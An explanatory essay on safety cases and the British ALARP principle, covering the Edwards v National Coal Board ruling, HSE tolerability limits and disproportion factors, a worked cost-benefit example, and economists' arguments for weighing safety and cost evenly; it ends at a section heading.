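# How safety cases weigh risk reduction against other objectives in development decisions

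## What a safety case and the ALARP principle are

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The system might be a reactor, an oil platform, a military aircraft or a railway. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. The practice has since spread to carmaking, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and lately to developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

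In Britain, and in industries that follow British practice, "safe enough" usually means that risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The people responsible must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. A safety case of this kind therefore always depends on a decision that one more precaution would cost too much, and its writers must be able to defend that decision.

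### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary appears in *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, wrote mainly for its new staff. A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase. A risk is the likelihood that the hazard will cause harm, combined with how severe the harm would be. A probability such as "one in a thousand" therefore describes a risk only if the harm is also specified. HSE's example of a complete statement is that a worker in Great Britain has a less than one in 100,000 chance per year of a fatal accident at work.

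Residual risk is the risk that remains once the chosen measures are in place. Some risk will always remain unless the activity stops, and HSE tells its inspectors that people will sometimes come to harm even where a risk is ALARP. The duty holder is the person or organisation legally responsible for controlling the risk, such as the company that holds a nuclear site licence. According to Feakins and colleagues, the duty holder decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it.

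The duty holder is also legally responsible for having an adequate safety case. A company may hire contractors for the analysis or give a manager the title of "safety case owner", but it keeps that responsibility, according to *Safety cases*, the guide used by inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British nuclear regulator.

Suppose a chemical plant wants to run a pressurised tank. Its safety case claims that the tank will not burst even if the pump that feeds it jams at full power. The argument is that a relief valve opens at a pressure well below what the steel can bear, and that a second valve of a different make opens if the first one sticks. The evidence consists of the strength calculation for the steel, bench tests of both valves and the maintenance records. A reader needs the argument to see why this evidence matters and what is missing from it, such as a test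 of the valves in a hard frost. Both valves could still stick at once, and the ALARP principle governs whether the plant can accept this residual risk or must pay for a third valve.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists two parts of a safety case besides arguments and evidence: the objectives the system has to meet and the scope within which the case holds. The tank's case, for example, might hold for only one chemical. The paper also stresses that a safety case has to reach a conclusion about outcomes. A record showing that the works followed the design code would not be enough, because someone still has to explain why following the code makes this tank safe. The system counts as unsafe until the duty holder's argument shows otherwise.

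Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram so that a reviewer can trace each claim to its support. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one such notation, Goal Structuring Notation. But a diagram can still leave out the reasoning, and Feakins and colleagues criticize a published sketch for an AI system in which evidence is attached directly to the claim, with no argument in between.

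### The mine roadway

The phrase "reasonably practicable" is older than the safety case. It appeared in the Coal Mines Act 1911, and its accepted meaning comes from a court case about a death underground.

Joseph Edwards was a timberman at Marine Colliery. He was walking along a travelling road, a passage miners use to get to and from work, when a large part of the side fell on him and killed him. The side contained a hidden "glassy slant", a mass of hard, slippery material that does not bind to the surrounding rock. This one was a fossilised tree, and there had been no sign of it. The road was only 400 yards long, and props secured roughly half of it, but not the place where Edwards died.

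The 1911 Act required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed to do so had a defence only if he could prove that securing the road had not been reasonably practicable. The National Coal Board, which had taken over the country's mines less than a year before the accident, relied on that defence. Its lawyers argued that nobody could have known about this particular slant, so a duty to prop this road would be a duty to prop every road in every mine, which no owner could bear. The opposing lawyers answered that cost was irrelevant and that the court should not even hear evidence about it. The trial judge found for the Board.

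In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal had to decide whether cost counts at all and, if so, whether the Board had shown that the cost was too great. All three judges accepted that cost can count, one of them with visible reluctance, but all three found against the Board.

In the wording that lasted, Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". Before any accident, the owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has a defence if there is shown to be a gross disproportion between the two, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". Asquith drew on Lord Atkin's judgment in *Coltness Iron v Sharp* (1938) but added the word "gross". Atkin had found the burden of any other protection "so disproportionate" that he excused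 a mine owner for leaving machinery unguarded for a few minutes during a repair.

The Board lost because it had no evidence to weigh against the risk. According to the summary of the ruling in CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), its officials had never considered whether they could reasonably support this roadway, although more than half of the existing roads already had artificial support. The Board might have won with better evidence. Lord Justice Tucker suggested that it could have produced a plan for securing all the roads in order of priority and shown that it could not reasonably have reached this one in time. The ruling therefore required the Board to think through its precautions in advance at least as much as it required physical supports.

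The judges did not say how large a disproportion has to be before it is gross, a gap that regulators and industries later tried to fill with numerical factors. They also disagreed about what to weigh. Lord Justice Singleton looked only at the road where Edwards died. Tucker looked mainly at that part of the mine, but also considered everything else the owner had to do. Asquith was willing to consider either the single road or the mines as a whole, and found the evidence lacking on both. Propping every road in the country is a far bigger job than propping another 200 yards, so whoever chooses the unit can influence the answer. The lawyers for the Edwards side identified the remedy, which is to use the same unit for costs and benefits. If the cost for the whole industry is counted, so are all the miners whom the props would protect.

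### From mine roads to a general duty

British safety law before 1974 consisted largely of detailed rules for particular industries. Esbester's history of the reform cites rules on the size of guards for particular machines. There were too few inspectors to cover all workplaces, and by 1970 around five million people had no regulations protecting them. A committee under Lord Robens reviewed the system and reported in 1972. Its most fundamental conclusion was that there are "severe practical limits" on how far outside agencies can raise standards through negative regulation (reproduced in a document published by the Queensland Parliament, 2018). Robens wanted industry to regulate itself more effectively.

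Section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires employers to protect the health, safety and welfare of their staff at work "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 extends the duty to other people whom the business may put at risk, such as neighbours and passers-by. Those who design or make articles for use at work have separate duties, including a duty to do the research needed to discover risks and, where reasonably practicable, to remove or minimise them. The Act thus limited every employer's duty by a qualification that had earlier excused mine owners, and HSE still gives its staff Asquith's words as the definition of "reasonably practicable". The Act's phrase is abbreviated to SFAIRP, which HSE treats as interchangeable with ALARP except in formal legal drafting, though some engineers do not.

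A law like this sets a goal and leaves the method to the duty holder. An inspector can measure whether a guard is the right size, but judging whether an employer has done everything reasonably practicable requires knowing what else the employer could have done, what it would have cost and how much risk it would have removed. The employer is usually the one who knows this. In most workplaces, HSE simplifies the judgement by expecting the employer either to follow recognised good practice or to show that its alternative works at least as well. New technologies may have no good practice to follow, and existing good practice may not be enough for complex plants. In those cases the duty holder has to argue from first principles, and in some high-hazard industries it must put the argument in writing. A licence condition requires nuclear operators to produce an adequate safety case for any operation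 that may affect safety, and ONR expects them to use it to show that they have met their nuclear safety duties under the 1974 Act. ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)* notes that most of the other licence conditions also set goals and leave the specifics to the operator.

Under Section 40 of the Act, an employer accused of failing in such a duty must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. When a member of Parliament asked the government to move this burden of proof to the prosecution, the minister, Harold Walker, refused. He reasoned that defendants will already have considered what is practicable, because the law requires them to (Hansard, 1975). Asquith's point about timing applies here too, since an employer who did the computation beforehand can present it in court.

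Safety cases risk becoming documents that companies write for the regulator and then forget. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced a single new guide to replace two older ones, after a government-commissioned taskforce had called for a reset. ONR wants safety cases to go back to being working documents that operators use to run a plant safely. It also hopes that simpler cases will help Britain build nuclear capacity faster and more cheaply without weakening standards, so the cost of producing a safety case is now also a consideration.

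### Three decisions that people confuse

"The risk is ALARP" can sound like the answer to several questions at once. For the colliery, these include whether anyone should dig coal there at all, how much of the road should have props, and whether the morning shift may walk down it tomorrow. The judges in *Edwards* dealt only with the question about props.

Whether an activity should exist depends on its benefits as well as its dangers, and the decision often belongs to someone other than the safety engineer, such as a board of directors or Parliament. In *Daborn v Bath Tramways* (1946), three years before *Edwards*, Asquith observed that if all trains kept to five miles an hour there would be fewer accidents, "but our national life would be intolerably ...". Radiation protection has a separate rule for this decision, the justification principle, which requires a practice to do more good than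 harm before anyone works on reducing its risks.

The ALARP test was made to decide how far to reduce a risk. It compares an activity with and without an extra measure. A factory could pass the test for every measure anyone can think of and still make a product that is not worth the residual risk.

Safety cases inform decisions about whether an activity may start or continue. ONR wants an adequate safety case before a project moves to its next stage. Before construction begins, for example, there should be confidence that the structure will perform its safety function and that the layout does not rule out safe operation. Buhl and colleagues describe safety cases as a basis for "go/no go" decisions on whether to build, deploy, procure or license a system. A refusal may be temporary, for instance because a test result is missing. It may also mean that the risk exceeds a tolerability limit,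 a level that rules out an activity except in exceptional circumstances. Permission is not final, since nuclear operators must periodically review their safety cases and the decision can change.

When people confuse these decisions, they end up arguing about different questions. A company can truthfully say that its plant's risks are ALARP when the objection is that the plant should wait for a better design, or that nobody needs it. An opponent who wants the plant delayed or cancelled gains little by winning an argument over whether it needs a third relief valve.

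Even people who keep the decisions separate disagree about how to weigh risk reduction against other objectives. HSE holds that a duty holder must adopt a measure unless the sacrifice it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Economists who apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis would adopt a measure only if its benefits outweigh its costs, with no extra weight for safety. In the cricket-ball case *Bolton v Stone* (1951), Lord Reid refused to consider the difficulty of precautions when a risk is substantial, and advocates of absolute limits on catastrophic risk take a similar line. Some safety engineers see little conflict between safety and other objectives because they consider safety part of good design. Some frontier AI developers argue that holding back can increase risk if less careful rivals go ahead.

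## The view that a measure may be refused only if its cost is grossly disproportionate

HSE and ONR both expect a duty holder to take every practicable precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The duty holder should therefore adopt a measure even if it costs as much as it is worth, or somewhat more. This reflects one of the principles in HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), "a transparent bias on the side of health and safety".

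HSE takes the rule from *Edwards*, but its guidance also contains reasons that don't depend on the case. One is that the people who create an industrial risk often don't bear it. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (HSE, 1988, revised 1992) gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people living near it while people further away share the benefits. A household below the dam can't refuse the risk in the way a rock climber can refuse a climb that seems too dangerous. If the dam's owner only had to weigh cost and risk evenly, it could save itself £110 by leaving that household with a risk valued at £100.

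The other reason is that risk estimates are uncertain. According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance for inspectors of hazardous installations such as chemical plants, an estimate of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Suppose a company calculates that a measure costs five times what it is worth. If the accident is actually ten times as likely as the company thinks, the measure costs only half what it is worth, and people may die without it. The company also has a motive to underestimate the risk, because it both produces the estimate and pays for the measure.

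An estimate can be too high as well as too low. HSE also expects cautious figures in the calculation before anyone applies a bias to the result, so the same uncertainty can count twice. Uncertainty supports some margin for safety but does not determine its size. The argument about who bears the risk is stronger, because it would still apply if the estimates were better.

### The tolerability limits

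The procedure starts by establishing the level of risk, before considering the cost of reducing it. A cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an activity whose risk is above the tolerability limit.

The limits come from the nuclear industry. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk is tolerable. In response, HSE looked at the risks British workers already ran and found that the most any substantial group ordinarily accepted was about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers, faced more. HSE made 1 in 1,000 the limit for workers.

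For members of the public, HSE set the limit ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000 a year, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. Michael Barnes, who led a later inquiry into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point, wanted 1 in 100,000. HSE kept its own figure as the limit for large industrial plants in general but adopted Barnes's as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, because they could broadly achieve it.

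HSE also set a level below which it would be unreasonable to demand further spending. This is an annual risk of death of 1 in a million, roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, and HSE calls risks below it "broadly acceptable". The legal duty still applies to these risks, but inspectors will not usually press for further reductions. The ALARP test matters most for risks between 1 in a million and the upper limit.

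In 2001 HSE extended this scheme to other industries and added a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. The risk of an accident that would kill 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if the accident's estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure comes from studies of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable.

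All these numbers are based on risks that people or ministers had already tolerated, which does not show that they were right to tolerate them. The numbers also exclude very little, and HSE acknowledges that the limits for individuals "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 13,000 in farming and forestry, far below the limit for workers, although the most dangerous jobs in an industry are riskier than its average. HSE calls the figures guidelines and does not apply them rigidly. For instance, emergency crews may exceed them briefly while saving lives.

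### Good practice and the list of further measures

A duty holder whose risk is tolerable next applies relevant good practice. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines this as the standards for controlling a risk that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law in that kind of case. They may come from an official code of practice, HSE's own guidance, a standards body or a trade association. Good practice is less demanding than best practice, which usually goes beyond the legal minimum. HSE also warns duty holders not to assume that a practice reduces risks ALARP just because the whole industry follows it.

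HSE treats good practice as a minimum because someone has already weighed its costs against its benefits. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* therefore does not allow a company to use its own calculation to justify doing less. The company may still choose an equally effective alternative, because good practice has no legal basis of its own, according to ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*.

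For most workplaces the procedure ends here. Where good practice is not enough, the duty holder has to list what else would reduce the risk. ONR summarises the remaining work as two questions: what more could the operator do, and why should it not do it? The first choice is to remove the hazard, for example by switching to a hydraulic fluid that does not burn. The next is to keep less of the dangerous substance on site, followed by adding equipment or instructions to control it.

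HSE wants each option compared with the same starting point, normally the existing plant. For a plant not yet built, the starting point is a design known to be reasonably practicable. If several options pass the gross disproportion test, the duty holder must choose the option or combination that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.

HSE also expects the duty holder to assess a measure location by location, because one that costs too much to fit everywhere may still be justified at the worst spots. This partly resolves the disagreement in *Edwards* about whether to weigh one stretch of road or the whole mine, since the owner has to consider both.

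The test applies only to measures that someone has thought of, so the result depends on how good the list of measures is. Under HSE's approach for hazardous installations, the risks are ALARP if neither the operator nor the inspectors can identify a further measure that looks reasonable.

### Which costs and benefits count

The next step is to cost each measure. HSE lets a company count what it pays to install, operate and maintain the equipment and to train people to use it. If a new guard slows a machine, the lost output also counts. Losses from a temporary shutdown count only if the company shuts the plant solely to fit the measure. If the work could wait for planned maintenance, the company has to show that waiting would not change whether the cost is grossly disproportionate.

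When an oil platform stops for safety work, the oil stays in the field and the company can sell it later. HSE therefore lets the company count the interest lost through the delay and some extra operating costs towards the cost of the measure, but not the value of the oil. HSE also excludes "gold plating", meaning a deluxe version of a measure where a standard one would do. The company subtracts any savings, such as those from less damage to equipment, from the cost.

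The comparison includes benefits to the wider community but only those costs that fall on the duty holder. If safety work closes a road, the company cannot count drivers' lost time as a cost. This biases the comparison towards safety, in addition to the bias created by requiring gross disproportion.

HSE also considers any danger that a measure creates. A fan that blows fumes out of a workshop protects the workers but exposes people outside to the same fumes, so the harm outside reduces the fan's benefit. If the new danger is of a different kind, the duty holder must control it separately. The duty holder should not adopt a measure that would still create more risk than it prevents.

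HSE excludes both the company's ability to pay and the project's financial viability, so a company cannot argue that a precaution would make its plant unprofitable. HSE says this keeps a level playing field. Otherwise, a struggling firm could lawfully expose its workers to more danger than a richer competitor could. The lawyers Elliott and Appleby, writing for a health and safety magazine, quote the Court of Appeal making the same point in *R v Howe* (1999), where it refused to let a company's size or financial strength affect the standard of care.

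Elliott and Appleby would exempt public bodies. They argue that Parliament decides what the National Health Service can spend, so health and safety law cannot sensibly require it to spend more. The objection has some force, because a hospital that spends a fixed budget on a costly precaution has less left for treating patients, some of whom may die as a result. A private firm, by contrast, can raise its prices or close. ONR nevertheless holds every duty holder to the same standard, whatever its resources.

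HSE counts as benefits the deaths, injuries and illnesses that a measure would prevent and, where relevant, any environmental damage, evacuations and use of the emergency services that it would avoid. Comparing these with costs requires a monetary value for each. The value of preventing a death was about £1 million in 2001. HSE explains that this figure reflects what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, and is not a price on anyone's life. An average person would pay about £10 to reduce a risk of death by 1 in 100,000, so 100,000 people would together pay £1 million and can expect one fewer death among them. HSE doubles the value for deaths from cancer because it believes that people would pay more to avoid them.

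Most measures cost money now and save lives over many years, so the discount rate can matter a great deal. HSE's 2003 figures are a minimum of 3.5% a year for costs and a maximum of 1.5% for health and safety benefits. The rate for benefits is lower because people value safety more as they grow richer. HSE assumes that the value of preventing a fatality will rise by about 2% a year, which cancels most of the ordinary discount.

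### The disproportion factor

The duty holder may refuse a measure only if its cost, divided by the value of the risk it removes, is larger than the disproportion factor. A factor of 1 would give cost and risk reduction equal weight. With a factor of 10, the duty holder must spend up to £10 to remove £1 worth of risk.

HSE has no formula for the factor, but it reports some rules of thumb. Its nuclear directorate started from the factors HSE had given the Sizewell B inquiry, which were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. For hazardous installations, HSE tells inspectors to use a factor of at least 1, and possibly at least 2, when a risk is close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 when it is at the tolerability limit. Between those levels of risk, the factor is a matter of professional judgement.

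The factor rises with the risk partly because of Lord Justice Tucker's remark in *Edwards* that the greater the risk, "the less will be the weight to be given to the factor of cost". HSE infers that a duty holder should accept a larger disproportion when the risk is higher, but concedes that no authoritative case law considers the point. Tucker's remark does not settle whether the factor should rise. Even if cost and benefit were weighed equally, a greater risk would justify more spending, because removing it brings a greater benefit. A rising factor increases the justified spending further.

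HSE's other reason is that mistakes in the calculation do more harm when the risk is high, because they lead to more unexpected deaths and injuries. This gives the second increase a purpose. But HSE notes in a footnote that the greatest uncertainties usually concern unlikely, very severe accidents. Such an accident may pose only a small yearly risk to any one person, so a factor based on individual risk alone could be lowest where the estimates are least certain. HSE tries to correct for this by giving extra weight to accidents that could kill many people at once.

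### A measure costing £300,000

Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill ten people. A new safety system would cut that chance to 1 in 100,000 a year for the 25 years the plant has left. It would cost £300,000, all paid at the start.

The system lowers the yearly chance of the accident by 9 in 100,000. Multiplying by ten deaths and 25 years gives the expected number of lives saved:

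0.00009 × 10 × 25 = 0.0225

If preventing a death is valued at an illustrative £2 million, the benefit is worth £45,000. The system costs 6.7 times as much, so it would easily fail a test that gave cost and benefit equal weight.

With a factor of 10, the company must spend up to £450,000, so it has to buy the system. With a factor of 3, it has to spend only up to £135,000 and may refuse. Both factors are within the range that HSE reports, so whether the company must buy the system depends on which one applies.

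Whether the company must pay may depend on who the ten people are. If they are neighbours who are always at home, each faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of death every year from this accident alone. That is the limit for the public, where the factor is at least 10, so the company must pay. If they are workers, the same chance is only a tenth of their limit. The factor is then no more than 3 by the rule of thumb from Sizewell B, and the company may refuse. Treating the two cases differently, though ten people die in each, makes sense if the bias towards safety exists to protect people who did not choose the risk, but much less sense if it exists only to allow for uncertainty.

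The result also depends on the assumptions behind the £45,000:

| Assumption | Value of risk removed | Cost divided by benefit | With a factor of 3 | With a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | £45,000 | 6.7 | May refuse | Must buy |
| Benefits discounted at 1.5% a year | £37,300 | 8.0 | May refuse | Must buy |
| Benefits discounted at 3.5% a year | £29,700 | 10.1 | May refuse | May refuse |
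| Accident three times as likely, no discounting | £135,000 | 2.2 | Must buy | Must buy |

The discounted rows count each year's benefit at the end of that year. In the third row, a higher discount rate is just enough to let the company refuse the system even with a factor of 10, which is why HSE's ceiling of 1.5% matters. In the last row, the accident is three times as likely as the company thought, both before and after the measure, so the company has to buy the system even with a factor of 3.

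An error of that size would not be unusual, since HSE warns that the inputs to such a calculation may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. HSE does not find a refusal compelling when the ratio exceeds the disproportion factor by a multiple smaller than this uncertainty, unless the company has used the extreme value in the uncertainty range. Here the ratio of 6.7 is only about 2.2 times the disproportion factor of 3. The company may refuse on the arithmetic, but an inspector could ask it to justify its figures.

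HSE's example in the checklist is an explosion at a chemical plant that would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. The chance of the explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant has 25 years to run. HSE values each death at £1,336,800 and adds a value for the injuries, which makes eliminating the risk worth £9,283. HSE considers a disproportion factor of more than 10 unlikely, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000, and it would have to justify using a smaller factor.

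The explosion would kill twice as many people as the accident in the £300,000 example, but preventing it justifies much less spending because it is so much rarer. Injuries make up 28% of the benefit in HSE's calculation, and the £300,000 example leaves them out. Adding them in the same proportion would raise the example's benefit to about £62,000 and lower its ratio of cost to benefit to 4.8, still between the two factors. HSE offers the method only for coarse screening, and a cost-benefit analysis cannot make an ALARP case by itself. The plant would first have to meet good practice, whatever that cost, so the £93,000, which may look absurdly small for preventing an explosion with 360 casualties, is not a limit on its total safety spending.

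### No authority fixes what "gross" means

One objection is that the rule is too vague for anyone to follow. A company can calculate that a measure costs six times what it is worth and still not know whether the law requires it. Breaking this law is a crime, and directors can go to prison for it. Elliott and Appleby report that a House of Commons committee raised the lack of clarity in 2008 and asked for the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to review the term "reasonably practicable", but the government declined.

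HSE acknowledges that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, and it insists on judging case by case. It defends this approach by arguing that few decisions require a disproportion factor. Good practice settles the ordinary ones, and where it does not, HSE suggests looking at the factor others have applied to similar hazards. ONR considers the test mainly qualitative and wants a reasoned explanation, supported by numbers, of why the operator should not do more.

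This is a fair answer for a warehouse or a building site. It works less well for a plant with no close equivalent, where established good practice gives no further guidance and there may be no earlier factor to copy. But if the factor were fixed, companies could adjust their estimates until each unwanted measure came out just above it, which would be easy when the estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten. HSE publishes a range and the reasons for moving within it, which gives a company some warning of what an inspector will expect but does not tell the company with the £300,000 safety system what to do.

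### Whether the law requires "gross" at all

A more serious legal objection is that HSE may have the test wrong. Elliott and Appleby point out that *Edwards* was a claim for compensation, decided 25 years before the 1974 Act. The court also never applied the test that made the case famous, because it lacked the evidence to do so.

They also cite later judgments, including *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), in which the House of Lords considered what "reasonably practicable" means. Two of the judges referred to Asquith's judgment, but no judge used the words "gross disproportion". Lord Reid thought that a practicable precaution must be taken unless taking it would be unreasonable "in all the circumstances". Lord Oaksey's test was whether the time, trouble and expense were "disproportionate to the risk involved".

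The most direct criticism comes from the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). A woman who had worked in a noisy knitting factory claimed that her employer was responsible for her hearing loss. The Factories Act 1961 required workplaces to be safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". The court found for the employers by three to two. Elliott and Appleby report that Lord Mance, in the leading judgment, called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". In his view, the law simply requires an employer to do everything reasonably practicable.

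Defenders of the test can reply that *Baker* was mainly about knowledge. The employers won because they had followed the accepted noise standards of their time, and the court did not have to decide how much they should have spent relative to the value of the hearing saved. Both dissenting judges referred to gross disproportion. Later in 2011, in *R v Tangerine Confectionery and Veolia*, the Court of Appeal accepted that *Baker* was relevant to the 1974 Act, but mainly to the question of which risks an employer should foresee. It did not say whether a disproportion must be gross. ONR still calls gross disproportion the usual test in a guide that cites *Tangerine*, and relies on *Edwards* "and subsequent rulings".

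Dropping the word "gross" would not necessarily make the weighing even. Under Lord Reid's version, the employer must still take the precaution unless there is a good enough reason not to, and an employer accused under the 1974 Act would still have to prove its case. A court could easily decide that saving £110 is not a good enough reason to leave someone else with £100 worth of danger.

Elliott and Appleby go further. They suggest using a value of about £500,000 per death prevented in criminal cases and £1.5 million in civil ones, because a criminal conviction requires stronger proof than a claim for compensation. On these figures, refusing the £300,000 safety system would be a crime only if the system had cost less than £11,250. A weakness of the proposal is that it gives the employer the benefit of any doubt about the figures. As Elliott and Appleby note, the burden of proof falls on the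 employer, so such doubt should count against the employer.

In November 2025 the dispute moved from the courts to the government. Fingleton (2025), who headed a taskforce on nuclear regulation, told the prime minister in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that regulators often made decisions that were too cautious and too costly for the risk involved. He wanted the government to set the national standard for tolerable risk. According to Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, the taskforce also recommended regulations to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the level of risk. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed a nearly identical test to the taskforce. The change would apply well beyond nuclear power, because the 1974 Act covers every employer.

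Two days after the taskforce reported, the government published *Nuclear industry principles* (2025), guidance prepared with industry and regulators on applying ALARP more consistently and proportionately. It does not change the legal duties. The taskforce's recommendation weakens both sides of the legal argument, because new regulations to clarify the test would be unnecessary if Lord Mance's remark had already disposed of it or if *Edwards* had put it beyond doubt. HSE's reading is reasonable, and regulators have used it for decades, but it rests on a sentence from 1949 that no later court has firmly adopted or rejected for the purposes of the 1974 Act.

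### Removing an existing safeguard

The same arithmetic can be used to argue for removing a safety measure. Suppose the company bought its £300,000 safety system and then found that maintenance costs £8,000 a year. Over 25 years, it would spend £200,000 on maintenance to prevent harm worth £45,000, a ratio of 4.4. With a factor of 3, the company might argue that the cost of keeping the system is grossly disproportionate, so it may switch the system off. The offshore oil and gas industry calls this argument "reverse ALARP", and OGUK's *Guidelines on Risk Related Decision Making* (2022) has a section on avoiding it.

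Under HSE's rules, the argument fails for several reasons. The weighing normally starts from the present situation, in which the safeguard is working. The gross disproportion test exists to excuse a duty holder from reducing risk further, so it does not cover removing a safeguard. HSE also refuses to accept an option that is much cheaper but protects people less. In setting its own policy, HSE aims for standards to be "improved or at least maintained" whenever possible. And if the safeguard is part of current good practice, the company cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to argue against it.

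The purchase price is also irrelevant to whether the company should keep the system, because switching it off would not recover the £300,000. Only the upkeep still counts, and most safeguards cost far less to maintain than to install. If maintenance were £400 a year, keeping the system for the 25 years would cost £10,000 and prevent £45,000 worth of harm. That would justify keeping it even if cost and harm were given equal weight.

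HSE lets duty holders alter or relax their controls when circumstances change, provided that the risks remain ALARP. For hazardous installations, HSE expects this to be exceptional and gives two examples: new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, and a significant fall in the number of people at risk. In both, the safeguard has become less useful, which is not the case when a company merely no longer wants to pay for it.

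The policy makes it hard for a series of small savings to erode safety when each looks sensible on its own. However, two identical plants can face different demands because one of them once installed something extra. A company that expects to have to keep every safeguard it tries also has a reason not to try one that the law does not yet require.

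## The view that safety and cost should be weighed evenly

Welfare economists judge a policy by its total effect on people's wellbeing. Their reasoning implies that the disproportion factor should be 1, which gives cost and safety equal weight. They argue that money spent on one hazard cannot be spent on another, so giving safety extra weight in one place can lead to more deaths overall.

Suppose a transport ministry has £100 million for safety and values preventing a death at £2 million. New signalling would prevent one death for every £10 million spent, and safer road junctions would prevent one for every £2 million. The signalling costs five times the value of its benefit, so a rule that requires safety measures costing up to ten times their benefit would oblige the ministry to buy it. Spending the whole budget on signalling would save ten people, when the same money spent on junctions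 would have saved fifty.

This argument holds only if the money would otherwise have gone to the junctions. A ministry with a fixed budget does face that choice, but a chemical company that avoids buying a relief valve will more likely cut its prices or pay its shareholders. Economists would still object to making the company buy the valve, because its customers and shareholders lose something worth more than the small reduction in risk. But that objection is about welfare in general, and it is weaker than the claim that buying the valve leads to more deaths.

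Safety spending might also cause deaths indirectly. If rail passengers pay for safer trains through higher fares, some will drive instead, which is more dangerous. Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, reports that he and a colleague tested this for Britain and found that the overall change in safety would be small.

The British Treasury shares much of the economists' view. Its *Managing risks to the public* (2005) asks departments to use consistent, evidence-based values, which the Treasury expects to increase spending on some risks and reduce it on others. But the Treasury departs from even weighing where health and safety law requires the gross disproportion test, and it accepts that high risks should be reduced "virtually whatever the cost implications".

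### What people would pay for a little more safety

To weigh safety against cost, the Treasury needs a value for preventing a fatality. Researchers usually get one by asking members of the public how much they would pay for a small reduction in their own risk, such as a safety feature that cuts their chance of dying this year from 8 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000. An average answer of £50 implies £1.25 million per death prevented, which was the Department for Transport's value in 2002.

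In another kind of question, people imagine an injury from a road accident and choose between a treatment with a certain but imperfect result and one that will either restore normal health or kill them. The risk of death they would accept indicates how bad they think the injury is.

The Treasury says departments should not use the value of preventing a fatality for a known individual, or to settle insurance and compensation claims. It tells them to use the national average even when the people at risk are poor. Otherwise a ministry would spend less on protecting a poor district because its residents could pay less. The Treasury also tells departments not to lower the value solely because the people at risk are old.

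Researchers have also studied whether people value preventing some deaths more than others. Evans describes three British studies by the economists Michael Jones-Lee, Graham Loomes and their colleagues. The first, in 1995, found that people would pay 50% more to prevent a death on the London Underground than one on the roads. Later work with different methods found no difference between rail and road. None of the three studies found a reason to give deaths extra weight when many people die in the same accident. This contradicts HSE's practice of doing so, at least if that practice is meant to reflect what the public would pay.

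Evans believes that modern monetary values for preventing a fatality have made gross disproportion unnecessary. The compensation for the miner's death in *Edwards* was £984, or about £27,000 in 2009 prices, whereas the official value of preventing a fatality in 2009 was £1.59 million, about 60 times as much. He supposes that the judges had sums like the £984 in mind and so needed a large margin to make up for such a low value. This is a guess, as the judges put no monetary value on the risk. The rail regulator replied that Parliament would have chosen different words in 1974 if it had wanted a different test. Still, Evans has identified a real change, because applying a factor of 3 to £1.59 million requires far more spending than applying it to £27,000.

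Britain and the United States now assign very different values to preventing a death. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Britain's Department for Transport used just over £2 million in the early 2020s. The American value comes mainly from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs, and the British one from surveys. At recent exchange rates, the American value is around five times the British one, so an American analyst who weighs cost and safety evenly would require about as much spending to prevent a death as a British analyst who multiplies the British value by 5.

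The values differ even within the British government. The Treasury's appraisal manual, the Green Book, values a quality-adjusted life year (one year of life in full health) at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, according to a ministerial answer of March 2025 in Parallel Parliament's *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025). NICE, which assesses treatments for the National Health Service, generally used £20,000 to £30,000 at the time, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025). A year of healthy life could therefore be worth more than twice as much in a government safety appraisal as in a decision about a new drug.

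### The J-value

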